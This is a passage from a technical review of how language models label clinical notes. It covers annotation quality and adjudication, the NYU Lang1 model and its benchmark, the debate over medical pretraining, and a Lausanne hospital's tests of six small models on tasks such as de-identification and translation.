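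Using one annotator per hospital also makes it impossible to separate differences in labelling from differences between patients. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) had 46 models check 380 notes for 29 conditions. A medical student labelled the notes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a first-year radiology resident labelled those from Boston, both under a senior radiologist's supervision. Blood-loss anaemia was present in 26.5% of the Boston notes and 0.6% of the NIH notes. The hospitals treat different patients, but the two annotators may also have applied different definitions.

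Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1 in that study, 72.5%. Among models small enough for most hospitals to run, Qwen 2.5 14B reached 67% and Llama 3.1 8B 63%. Only 54% of the conditions that Llama 3.1 8B reported were in the reference standard, which would make it a poor labeller for a test set. But Mukherjee and colleagues had no notes labelled by both readers, so it is unclear how close to 100% even a perfect model could have come.

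### Repairing a reference standard

The usual remedy is to have two people label each note independently and a third settle their disagreements (adjudication). The main obstacle is clinicians' lack of time. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* had five intensive-care and respiratory doctors label 300 notes, and reports that their workload made recruiting them very difficult. A hospital that can't label every note twice could do so for a random subset, to at least measure how well the labellers agree.

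Double labelling works well against slips. If the two annotators in the multiple sclerosis study had erred independently, both would have been wrong on only about four of the 1,535 labels they agreed on. It works less well when annotators tend to make the same mistakes or when the definition is unclear. Hier and colleagues later reviewed features that GPT-5.2 had reported and the reference standard lacked, and found that some were probably valid, but they left the labels and scores unchanged. They did not review the features that GPT-5.2 had apparently missed, so they could only find labelling errors whose correction would raise the model's score. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, which labelled journal articles, two people extracted the information, but reviewers still corrected about a third of the audited labels for data sharing. The disputes were mostly about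 what counted as sharing. When the definition is unclear, a hospital has to rewrite it and relabel the notes.

*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* describes adjudication in useful detail:

- Two annotators answer each question about a patient's record independently and may abstain.
- A senior haematologist sees both answers side by side, with the evidence each annotator selected, and can choose either or give a third.
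- If only one annotator answered, the haematologist checks that answer instead of accepting it.
- If both abstained, or the haematologist also abstains, the question leaves the test.
- Each dispute goes into a category, which separates differences in wording from differences that matter clinically.

A separate adjudicator avoids the neurologist's conflict of interest. But dropping the questions that nobody would answer makes the test easier than working with the hospital's real records. The hospital should report how many questions it dropped and keep the labels from before adjudication. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition in Japanese* could not report annotator agreement because its team had not kept those labels.

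Experts can save time by reviewing only the cases in which a model and the label differ. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, an expert reviewed such cases among messages from people trying to stop smoking. The model and label differed on 15% of messages in the test set. In those cases, the label alone was wrong 39% of the time, the model alone 55%, and both 6%. The review therefore found errors in about 7% of the test labels.

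In the training set, the model's output differed from the label on only 0.7% of messages, and the review found errors in about 0.5% of the labels. The training labels were probably no better than the test labels. The model's output rarely differed from them because it had been trained on them. To find errors in training data, a hospital should divide the notes into, say, five parts and check each part with a model trained on the other four.

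The reviewer should not know which answer came from the model. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, a psychiatrist judged mismatches without being told which model produced the answer. A second review of 150 mismatches showed good agreement on which were truly ambiguous (kappa 0.82). But the psychiatrist also read the model's rationale, and a persuasive one could sway a reviewer toward a wrong answer.

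Reviewing only the notes where model and label disagree also favours the model used to find them, because its correct answers lead to corrections while the errors it shares with the labels remain. In the example with 1,000 notes, comparing the labels with a perfect model would reveal all 55 wrong ones, but comparing them with a model that copies the labeller would reveal none. A hospital therefore also needs to check a random sample of the notes where model and label agree.

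A small random sample can be enough to estimate the error rate. The Japanese team checked 200 random cases from its adjudicated test set and found that 8 (4%) needed correction, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 2 to 8%. Finding the individual missed cases takes longer. In the example, the 865 notes labelled "no case" include ten real cases, so a clinician who read 200 of the notes at random would find about two. Keyword rules, or a model unrelated to the labeller, could narrow the search because they are less likely to make the same errors as the labeller.

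## A small model trained on one health system's own notes

Some labels don't need an annotator, because hospitals already record whether a patient died, how long they stayed and whether they were readmitted. Jiang and colleagues used such labels to fine-tune and test Lang1, a family of generative models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Lang1 is the strongest case for a small specialised model, although part of its lead over other models comes from uneven comparisons.

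Lang1 was pretrained from scratch on web pages and notes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. The clinical text covers 11.7 million patients and contains about 80 billion tokens, and the web text contains 627 billion. Training drew equally on both. Training of the 1-billion-parameter model stopped after 314.5 billion tokens, which covered the clinical text about twice but only a quarter of the web text. Most of the published results concern this model.

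### Five predictions

The benchmark, called ReMedE, uses 668,331 notes and five tasks.

| Prediction | Note the model reads | Source of the label | Training notes | Share in the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge note | Later admission | 362,259 | 11.3% readmitted |
| Death in hospital | Admission note | Discharge status | 334,515 | 1.8% died |
| Length of stay, in four bands | Admission note | Length of the recorded stay | 334,515 | 23.9% stayed over 5 days |
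| Burden of chronic disease, in five bands | Admission note | Diagnosis codes | 256,676 | 31.6% scored above zero |
| Insurance denial | Admission note | Claim status | 41,842 | 13.9% denied |

The model receives a note followed by a multiple-choice question, such as whether the patient will return within 30 days. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes" relative to "no", so it doesn't need to generate any text.

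The main test uses notes from 2024, while the pretraining notes end in 2023 and the labelled training notes are older still. This order matches real use, because a hospital always applies a model to future patients, and treatments and writing habits change. Readmission scores fell as the gap between training and testing grew. Removing patients who were also in the training data changed the readmission AUROC only from 76.5% to 77%, so memorized patients don't explain the results.

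Jiang and colleagues kept only the first 512 tokens of each note for fine-tuning. The notes average more than 1,000 words, so this left out more than half of a typical note. They found no significant difference when they tested full notes, but they did so only with models that had not been fine-tuned, most of which performed close to chance. Fine-tuned models might still benefit from the rest of the note.

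### Before and after fine-tuning

Without fine-tuning, the models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% AUROC on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, predicting death in hospital, the best model, DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters), reached 94.2%. In a March 2026 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because signs of approaching death are well described in the published medical literature.

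GPT-4o averaged 59.5%, but this may understate its ability. The service doesn't provide the model's probabilities, so for most tasks the team asked each question ten times and counted the answers. This gives only 11 possible scores, so many patients tie. These tests also used just 1,000 notes each, which would include about 18 deaths.

The next table compares Lang1 with Llama 3.2, a general model of the same size. All figures are AUROC in per cent.

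| Model | Readmission | Death | Length of stay | Chronic disease | Denial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 1B, no fine-tuning | 48 | 56 | 55 | 54 | 43 | 51 |
| Llama 1B, no fine-tuning | 56 | 62 | 49 | 52 | 38 | 51 |
| Lang1 1B, one model per task | 77 | 96 | 77 | 90 | 87 | 85 |
| Llama 1B, one model per task | 72 | 95 | 73 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| Lang1 1B, one model for all tasks | 76 | 95 | 76 | 90 | 88 | 85 |
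| Llama 1B, one model for all tasks | 67 | 79 | 64 | 75 | 76 | 72 |

The revised version gives 85.2% for Lang1 and 72.4% for Llama, a gap of almost 13 points. But its score range for Llama matches the single model for all tasks, while its range for Lang1 matches the separate models for each task. When both use one model per task, the gap is about 3 points. The larger gap applies to a hospital that wants a single model for everything, where Lang1 has a real advantage. Llama's steep drop with a single model could be partly a failure of training, because the team tried only five short runs to choose its settings.

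Lang1 also beat a fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters, which averaged 80.5%. Clinical pretraining can't be the only reason, because the separate Llama models also beat the larger model. The team trained every parameter of the small models, but to fit the large one into memory they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Using LoRA may not have lowered the large model's score much. *Efficiency at scale* (Taylor, Ghose and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA typically comes close to full fine-tuning on clinical tasks, though the largest model it tested had 7 billion parameters.

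An AUROC of 77% is still modest in practice. Suppose the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who return and one for patients who don't. To catch 80% of readmissions, a hospital using Lang1 would flag about 47% of all patients going home, compared with 54% using Llama. Predicting death works much better. To catch 80% of deaths, the hospital would flag about 7% of admissions, and about one in five of the flagged patients would die.

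### What pretraining added

Lang1 did not learn to make these predictions from pretraining alone. As pretraining progressed, the model answered more reading comprehension questions correctly, but its AUROC on the five tasks stayed near or below 50%. General training in following instructions didn't help either.

Pretraining helped once labels were available. On readmission, the pretrained model scored 4.7 points higher than the same network fine-tuned from random parameters (7.0 points in the first version of the study). The network without pretraining so reached about 72%, the same as Llama, which was pretrained on 9 trillion tokens of general text. With more than 360,000 labelled notes, pretraining on general text seems to have added little on this task.

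The benefit was largest when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues compared Lang1 with a version of Llama 1B further pretrained on published biomedical text. With 100 labelled notes, Lang1 led by 17.9 points in predicting readmission. A hundred notes contain only about 11 readmissions, so the size of that lead must depend heavily on which notes were sampled, but Lang1 led at every sample size.

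The 7-billion-parameter version of Lang1 was only marginally better than the 1-billion one. Lang1 also scored just slightly higher on average than NYUTron, a 109-million-parameter encoder that the same group introduced in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. NYUTron beat traditional models by 5 to 15 points on the same five kinds of prediction, and its developers also ran it in a live trial without a comparison group. NYUTron needs a separate version for each task, but a hospital that can accept this may not need a generative model.

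### From New York to Boston

Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on MIMIC-III, the intensive-care notes from Boston, after fine-tuning them on labels from either hospital. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Prediction in Boston | Lang1, New York labels | Llama, New York labels | Lang1, Boston labels | Llama, Boston labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 66.4 | 60.8 | 67.7 | 58.3 |
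| Death | 83.7 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 77.3 |
| Length of stay | 65.2 | 61.6 | 64.8 | 55.2 |

Lang1's readmission score was about 10 points lower in Boston than in New York. The change of hospital seems to account for little of this gap, because fine-tuning on Boston's labels recovered only about 1 point. Readmission is probably harder to predict for the Boston patients, all of whom had been in intensive care.

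Llama did better with New York's labels than with Boston's. For readmission, this was because New York had more labels, and the advantage disappeared when the team cut the New York set to the size of the Boston one. A hospital that starts from a general model may therefore gain more from another hospital's large set of labels than from a small set of its own. With New York labels, Lang1's lead in predicting deaths was within the margin of error.

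### Why this doesn't solve the labelling problem

Hospital records supplied labels for 362,259 readmission notes, while the teams filling in the Turin form had ten labelled notes. But someone has to read a note to label whether it mentions leg swelling or whether a doctor blamed a rash on a drug, because no recorded event shows either. None of the five tasks tests whether Lang1 can find facts in a note and copy them correctly, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it would do registry work.

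Labels for one outcome can partly replace labels for another. After fine-tuning on readmission alone, Lang1 scored 84% on deaths and 77% on chronic disease, up from 56% and 54%. But it reached only 57% on insurance denial, compared with 87% when its training included denial labels.

Recorded labels also contain errors and odd definitions:

- If a patient returns to a hospital outside the NYU group, its records may show no readmission.
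- The death label covers only deaths before discharge, so a patient who goes home to die counts as a survivor.
- A claim counts as denied even if the insurer paid after an appeal.
- The chronic disease score comes from diagnosis codes, so a patient whose illness nobody coded appears healthier than they are.

The last task is meant to estimate the burden of disease when a patient's history is missing, but the team excluded stays without any diagnosis codes. The test may therefore leave out many of the patients for whom the prediction would be most useful.

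A model can learn consistent errors like these even when it has hundreds of thousands of labels, just as it can learn them from a large model's labels. A hospital should have someone check a random sample of recorded labels against the full record, including any letters from other hospitals.

### The case for medical pretraining

Researchers disagree about whether medical pretraining is worthwhile in general. The best early evidence in its favour comes from *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023), which tested 12 models on three tasks: judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another, answering questions about radiology reports, and finding follow-up instructions in discharge summaries. The table gives scores for six of the models, in per cent.

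| Model | Parameters | Main pretraining text | Sentence pairs: accuracy | Radiology questions: F1 | Follow-up: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 345 million | General | 85.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | Articles and notes | 90.0 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Notes | 87.2 | 74.5 | 66.3 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | Articles | 87.0 | 69.8 | 66.6 |
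| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 86.9 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3, prompted only | 175 billion | Not public | 80.5 | 61.9 | 14.6 |

The first two models have the same design and size, and the one pretrained on medical text scored 3 to 8 points higher. On the last two tasks, the gap between clinical and other models was largest when the team used only 5% or 10% of the training labels.

Training on journal articles was a poor substitute for training on notes. PubMedGPT, which was trained on articles, was far larger than the clinical encoder BioClinRoBERTa but scored lower on all three note tasks. It also scored lower on those tasks than GatorTron, another clinical encoder, despite beating it by 10 points on the US medical licensing exam. Knowing medicine and reading notes therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

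The main weakness is that all three tasks use notes from the MIMIC databases, which also supplied pretraining text for the clinical models. The models may have seen some of the test notes, though without their labels. The result is therefore stronger evidence for pretraining on a hospital's own notes, as with Lang1, than for buying a medical model pretrained elsewhere.

Taylor and colleagues, at Oxford, compared general, biomedical and clinical versions of encoders with 14 to 108 million parameters. Pretraining on biomedical or clinical text mattered most for the smallest models. But when Jiang and colleagues added more clinical notes to pretraining, their 1-billion-parameter model improved and their 100-million-parameter model did not. Both findings can be true, because a very small model may benefit greatly from some clinical text but lack the capacity to use much more.

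Lehman and colleagues also worked out when a small clinical model saves computation. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and reading a note takes about 2. Ignoring fine-tuning and differences in how models split words, the small model recovers the cost of its pretraining after reading this many tokens:

break-even tokens = 3 × small model's parameters × pretraining tokens ÷ (large model's parameters − small model's parameters)

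For Lang1 1B and a 70-billion-parameter model, the break-even point is about 14 billion tokens. A large health system in Florida writes about 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so it would break even within a year if it ran the model on every note. A hospital that made only the five predictions for about 98,000 patients a year, using 512 tokens for each prediction, would take about 55 years to break even.

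A general model with 1 billion parameters costs no more to run than Lang1 and needs no new pretraining. Jiang and colleagues estimate that pretraining Lang1 cost about $180,000 (30 days on 64 data-centre graphics cards). For that expense, Lang1 scores about 3 points higher in AUROC, on average, than separate Llama models.

### The case against it

In *CardioLM*, Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence on the other side. For each of seven European languages, they continued pretraining an existing encoder on 0.9 to 5.5 billion words of mostly medical text. They then fine-tuned both the original and the new version to mark diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs in 508 cardiology case reports, which contain more than 55,000 marked phrases in each language. The table gives F1 for exact matches, in per cent.

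| Language | Original encoder | Original: F1 | After further pretraining: F1 | One multilingual model: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | General | 68 | 70 | 71 |
| Romanian | General | 65 | 66 | 70 |
| Swedish | General | 66 | 69 | 71 |
| English | Medical | 64 | 65 | 71 |
| Italian | Medical | 63 | 64 | 70 |
| Spanish | Medical | 73 | 73 | 75 |

The table omits Dutch because the comparison is unsound. Danu and colleagues further pretrained a Dutch medical encoder, but their baseline for entity recognition was a different, general encoder.

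Further pretraining raised F1 by an average of 2 points for general encoders and by less than 1 point for encoders that were already medical. For individual entity types, the change ranged from a 4-point loss to a 4-point gain. F1 for drug names fell in Czech and Spanish when one model marked all four entity types.

The multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, had no extra medical pretraining but scored highest in every language, and it led by 13 points on one type of entity. Its lead may be due to its size as well as to learning from seven languages, since it is at least twice as large as the other encoders. Training a model of this size on one language at a time would separate the two effects.

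These results are weaker evidence about hospital notes than about published text. The case reports are edited articles, and in six of the seven languages they are machine translations from Spanish. Only about an eighth of the pretraining text was about cardiology, and much of the rest was translated journal abstracts. Clinicians rated the finished system on 20 documents that were more like hospital records, giving it an average of 73%, compared with 26% for a dictionary-based program. But there was only one rating per language, and the clinicians did not compare encoders with and without the extra pretraining. They also noticed that the system marked negated findings as if the patient had them, because the training labels did not record negation.

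General models have also done well against medical ones in other comparisons, including Qwen3 VL with MedGemma 1.5 and Llama 2 with Meditron-7B. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), general models tended to outperform medical ones, particularly at answering questions. The models compared differ in age and design as well as pretraining, so these results are better evidence of which model to choose than of what pretraining on medical text adds.

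### Which differences matter

The two sides mostly tested different kinds of training text. Lang1 and the models of Lehman and colleagues learned from notes written at a hospital that also supplied test data, while Danu and colleagues used mainly published text. Lang1's lead over the biomedical version of Llama suggests that this difference matters, since that model was also trained on medical text but not on the hospital's notes.

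The starting model matters too. The English, Italian and Spanish results show that an encoder already trained on millions of medical abstracts gains little from more of them. Lang1's gain was measured against Llama, a general model.

Pretraining is more valuable when labels are scarce. Lang1's 17.9-point lead came with 100 labelled notes, and the 5% setting for radiology questions in Lehman and colleagues' study had only about 245 answered questions. Each of Danu and colleagues' single-language models learned from roughly 45,000 marked phrases, enough to teach an encoder much of what it might otherwise have learned in pretraining. Danu and colleagues did not test smaller training sets, so *CardioLM* doesn't show whether pretraining would help a hospital with 20 labelled reports.

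The number of labels doesn't explain everything, however. Lang1 led the separate Llama model by 5 points on readmission, which had the most training notes of Lang1's five tasks, but by only 2 points on insurance denial, which had the fewest. The type of task probably matters too. A drug name is often recognisable from the word and its neighbours, whereas readmission depends on many weak clues spread through a note. A model trained on millions of similar notes may be better at combining these clues. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same models both kinds of task on the same notes, with the same number of labels.

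To judge whether a medical model will help, Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, before paying for fine-tuning. Among the three models they compared, the one that best predicted the answers to the benchmark's questions also scored highest after fine-tuning. In *CardioLM*, however, further pretraining cut a similar measure in Czech from about 56 to 7, but F1 rose by only 2 points. Danu and colleagues measured it on whole documents instead of on the answers to a task, which may be why it was a poor guide to F1. A safer test is to fine-tune a general and a medical model on the same few hundred labelled notes, repeat this with several random samples, and compare both models on notes that neither was trained on.

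## Six small models tested on seven tasks in a Lausanne hospital

Fine-tuning takes labelled notes and computing power, and many hospitals are short of both. The simplest alternative is to download a small model and give it instructions. Xu and colleagues tested this approach with six generative models on French records from Lausanne University Hospital.

Four of the six models are general: Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), Phi4 (14 billion), Falcon3 (10 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The other two, Meditron3-Phi4 and Meditron3, are versions of Phi4 and Llama 3.1 with further medical training. The team did not fine-tune any of the models, and its prompts contained no worked examples.

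| Task | Material | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a planted sentence | 500 discharge letters | F1 | 99.8% |
| Mark identifying details | 3,687 records | F1, averaged over types of detail | 34% |
| Find immune side effects of cancer drugs | 400 oncology discharge letters | F1, averaged over 12 side effects | 35% |
| Translate into English | 20 discharge letters | Similarity score and four clinicians | "Satisfied" on every criterion |
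| Summarise for clinicians | 40 discharge letters | Word overlap | 0.169 out of 1 |
| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | Readability formula and two clinicians | No gain in readability |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | Three clinicians | Below "satisfied" on every criterion |

Xu and colleagues conclude that small models are feasible for simple retrieval but inadequate for more complex work. That conclusion is fair for these six models when they are given only instructions. The study is weaker evidence about small models in general, because the models it tested are old and some of the scores are hard to interpret.

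### A purple dinosaur in a discharge letter

For the first task, the team took letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words and inserted "The dinosaur is called Jackson" a quarter of the way through and "Jackson is purple" three quarters of the way through. The model then had to name the dinosaur's colour. Half of the letters did not mention a dinosaur, to catch models that make up an answer.

The table compares F1 on this task with F1 on the two other extraction tasks, in per cent.

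| Model | Planted sentence | Identifying details | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 99.8 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral Small | 99.7 | 33 | 29 |
| Falcon3 | 97.7 | 34 | 23 |
| Phi4 | 92.8 | 34 | 35 |
| Meditron3 | 88.7 | 0 | 17 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 | 76.0 | 34 | 26 |

Llama 3.1 ranked first at finding the dinosaur and fifth at finding side effects. Meditron3-Phi4 ranked last at finding the dinosaur and third at finding side effects. The rank correlation between the two tasks is about zero, although six models are too few to measure it well.

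The planted sentence is easy to find because the question contains the word "dinosaur", which appears nowhere else in the letter. A short search program could look for that word, read the name beside it, look for the name again and copy the colour. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) similarly points out that in such tests the answer often comes straight after the search word, so near-perfect scores may overstate what a model can do with a long text.

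A harder test called NoLiMa removes the words that the question and the text share. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Clinical questions often share no words with the note either. A researcher may ask whether a patient takes a blood thinner when the note contains only "enox". The note may also describe a drug that the patient stopped last year or that a relative takes, and the dinosaur test has no equivalent of either.

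A hospital could use the test to reject a model with little effort, but passing it is not enough reason to choose one. Meditron3-Phi4 missed 39% of the planted answers, and about one in ten of the answers Meditron3 gave was wrong.

### Removing names, dates and addresses

Before researchers can share notes, someone usually has to remove the details that identify patients, which is called de-identification. The US privacy rule HIPAA lists 18 kinds of identifying details, including names, dates and record numbers. Developers usually prioritise sensitivity, the share of these details that a tool catches, because a missed name can expose a patient, though removing too much deletes clinical information.

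Xu and colleagues compared the six models with an encoder that the hospital had already fine-tuned. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, for three of the models and the encoder.

| Detail | Number in test | Mistral Small | Phi4 | Falcon3 | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 541 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Dates | 1,336 | 11 | 77 | 90 | 99 |
| Times | 314 | 83 | 88 | 87 | 100 |
| ID numbers | 25 | 26 | 51 | 31 | 81 |
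| Ages | 138 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 74 |
| Telephone numbers | 166 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Addresses | 571 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 79 |

The study's headline result is 34% for the best generative models and 94% for the encoder, but the two figures are calculated differently. The generative models' figure is the sum of the seven scores divided by eight, perhaps because the team planned for an eighth type of detail. The encoder's figure is an average that gives common details more weight. With a plain average over the seven types, the best generative model scores 39% and the encoder 90%. With the weighted average, they score 51% and 94%. The encoder's lead is therefore still very large, at 43 to 51 points instead of 60.

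Some of the low scores look like technical faults. Five of the six models scored exactly zero on names, including Falcon3, which did well on dates. Four models scored exactly 6% on telephone numbers, which are among the easiest details to recognise. The models may have returned the numbers in a format the scoring program did not accept, for example with different spacing.

The encoder's score may be too high. The 3,687 test records contain 3,091 identifying details, fewer than one each on average, so they are probably short passages rather than whole letters. The training documents came from the same labelling project, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how they separated the two sets, so related text may have been in both, as with the Japanese notes on ten cases. A high score is still plausible, since *Automatic de-identification of French electronic health records* reports an average F1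 of 97% for models trained on French discharge summaries.

In *Accelerating Clinical Text Annotation in Underrepresented Languages*, Xu, Loftsson and colleagues describe how the hospital made its encoder. It recruited 32 IT and research staff to label passages from 3,010 documents in two four-week contests, with a daily leaderboard and prizes. This took roughly 340 hours of staff time, based on the average hours reported. In one group, suggestions from a simple rule-based program cut the rate of boundary errors from 13% to 3%. When the team deliberately corrupted four in five suggestions in another group, the rate rose from 2% to 10%.

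That rule-based program had an average F1 of 77% by itself. It covered more types of detail than the later test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the hospital's own word lists and patterns probably worked better than any of the six generative models.

Some identifying details are recognisable only to people who know the hospital. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested eight language models on 100 notes from Texas Children's Hospital. The best, Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of the identifying details and missed 211, or about two per note. Sixty-one of the missed details were local, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of a building. Naming these types of local detail in the prompt reduced the number missed from 61 to 13. The gain may be smaller on new notes, because the team had identified the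 types from errors on the same 100 notes.

The annotators had missed local details too. The models flagged 414 details that were not in the reference standard, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them judged all 49 to be genuine. On the ten notes with the most disagreement, correcting the labels lowered Sonnet's sensitivity with the original prompt from 97% to 85%. *SHIELD* (2026) trained small models on varied notes and found that they transferred well between institutions for standard details but poorly for hospital-specific ones.

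### A patient named John Doe

Xu and colleagues explain only one of the zeros. When asked for names, Meditron3 answered "John Doe" for every record they tested. They suspect that safety training taught the model not to repeat personal details, but they had no version without that training to compare it with.

This explanation is incomplete, because Meditron3 also scored zero on dates and times, while Llama 3.1, the model it is built on, scored 49% on dates and 61% on times. A model would also give the same name every time if it copied a sample answer from its prompt. A hospital that sees this behaviour should therefore check the prompt and the answer format before blaming the model.

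A simple program can catch such answers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a toolkit in which the model lists the identifying details it has found and the software discards any that do not appear in the note. This check would discard "John Doe" but leave the patient's real name in the note. The hospital should therefore count the discarded answers, since a sudden rise would show that the model had stopped working.

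### Side effects that need a cause

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. They can also make it attack healthy organs, causing colitis, hepatitis or other inflammation. Phi4 was best at finding these side effects, with an average F1 of 35%. No model had an F1 above 9% on joint and muscle problems or 11% on neurological ones.

Phi4 and Llama 3.1 both scored 67% on pancreatitis, the highest score for any side effect. This may mean very little, because the study does not report how many letters mentioned each side effect, and a model that finds one of only two cases and raises no false alarms would also score 67%.

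The task is hard for large models too, because an illness counts only if the drug caused it. *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on records from two American health systems and several clinical trials. Its F1 averaged 55% for individual side effects in single notes and 61 to 63% for groups of side effects in patients' records. In 71% of the false positives reviewed, the patient had the illness, but the note gave another cause or none. Another 8% were real side effects that the annotators had missed. The paper also cites an earlier test of an open 7-billion-parameter model at two Boston hospitals, where it averaged 26% and 29% on four side effects. The Lausanne scores are therefore low but not unusual for small models without fine-tuning.

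Dividing the work into steps can help. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues used the hosted GPT-4.1-mini to check for six side effects separately. The system made each decision three times, and a further prompt settled disagreements. Its F1 for current side effects was 92%, compared with 78% when it made each decision once.

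These figures look far better than Lausanne's partly because they average in the F1 for absent findings, as the scores for the Turin form do. If Phi4 had an F1 of 97% for absent side effects, averaging the two would raise its 35% to 66%. Open models scored lower than GPT-4.1-mini in the same system. A list of 779 keywords did as well as some of the language models at detecting whether a side effect was present, so a hospital should try a keyword list first.

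### Translations that stopped early

Four clinicians each rated English translations of different discharge letters, 20 in total. On average, they were satisfied with Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small on every criterion, including accuracy and safety. This is the most encouraging result among the writing tasks, although some letters came from surgical services and were relatively simple.

Meditron3-Phi4 did much worse. Xu and colleagues found that it stopped after about 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 English words, although it could accept 8,000. They attribute this to its medical fine-tuning. The clinicians also found hallucinations in 11 of its 20 translations, compared with two for Phi4, the model it is built on. Stopping early doesn't explain invented text, so the model probably had a second fault that the team did not trace.

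Mistral Small had no hallucinations in 20 letters, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

A hospital would have chosen a different model if it had relied on the automatic score instead of clinicians' ratings. The score measures how similar the original and the translation are by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Phi4 ranked first with all three programs that the team used to calculate the score, but clinicians rated it only neutral.

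### Why word overlap fails on clinical text

Xu and colleagues used ROUGE to score the 40 summaries written for clinicians, and nobody read the summaries to judge their quality. ROUGE measures how many of the words or short phrases in a reference text also appear in the model's text. Xu and colleagues lowered the scores of summaries that exceeded the requested length of about 300 words.

Clinical shorthand makes such a score unreliable. Suppose the reference is "POD2 R THR. SOB o/n. ?PE, CTPA today", which has eight words.

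| Model's text | Reference words it contains | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Two days after her right hip replacement, she became breathless overnight. She will have a scan for a lung clot today. | 1 of 8 | Yes |
| POD2 R THR. No SOB o/n. No PE, CTPA today. | 8 of 8 | No |

The correct text scores 13% because it spells out the abbreviations. The second text scores 100%, although it negates both the breathlessness and the suspected clot. Xu and colleagues had the first problem when they tried to score diagnostic advice automatically. The clinicians' reports were short and full of local abbreviations, so they shared few words with the models' answers. The team therefore switched to human ratings.

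The best summary score, 0.169, is also hard to interpret because the study does not specify the reference text. If the reference was the discharge letter, even a perfect summary would score low. A 300-word summary of a 2,000-word letter can match at most 300 of its words, or 15%. The models' scores before the length penalty ranged from 11% to 29%, so they may have been close to the maximum. Xu and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of poor summaries, but the scores alone are not enough to show this.

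A doctor's summary can also be an unfair reference. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split 200 doctors' discharge summaries from MIMIC-III into 33,522 facts. A language model found support for only 18.8% of them in the earlier notes. The rest may come from conversations, decisions made at discharge or the doctor's reasoning. A model that drafts a summary from the notes alone could therefore reproduce every supported fact and still miss about four fifths of the reference. ROUGE scores followed agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than on the supported ones, so a hospital that used ROUGE to pick a model might reward good guesses over faithful summaries.

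### Letters for patients and advice for doctors

The models also rewrote discharge letters for patients, but by a French readability formula, none of the rewritten letters was easier to read than the originals, and some were harder. Two clinicians were dissatisfied with the readability and very dissatisfied with the tone, but rated the accuracy of the diagnoses between neutral and satisfactory. Xu and colleagues write that the letters satisfied neither clinicians nor patients, although no patients took part.

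In the last task, the models had to suggest diagnoses and treatment from a neurology patient's history, examination findings and test results, without the discharge letter. Three clinicians rated the answers on criteria such as accuracy and safety, and the ratings were mostly between dissatisfied and neutral. With ten cases, the study had little power to detect differences between the models. The only significant difference was that Mistral Small scored higher than Meditron3 on treatment accuracy.

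Ten cases are enough to show that these models make serious mistakes, but not that their small size is the reason. The clinicians didn't rate answers from a large model or a colleague, and strict raters might have been dissatisfied with those too.

### Would fine-tuning, examples or newer models help?

Fine-tuning probably explains much of the encoder's lead in finding identifying details. In the Japanese study of disease names, fine-tuning more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on physicians' notes. Other models that weren't fine-tuned have done as badly as those in Lausanne. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested three general models on sorting notes into six categories. The best F1 was 22% in English and 33% in Hindi, far below the scores of trained encoders. The paper warns that fine-tuned generative models might behave differently.

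Xu and colleagues left out fine-tuning because many hospitals lack the hardware. But the Lausanne hospital already had the labels, so it could have fine-tuned one of the smaller models, perhaps on rented or borrowed equipment that met its privacy rules. That would have separated the effect of the model's design from the effect of training.

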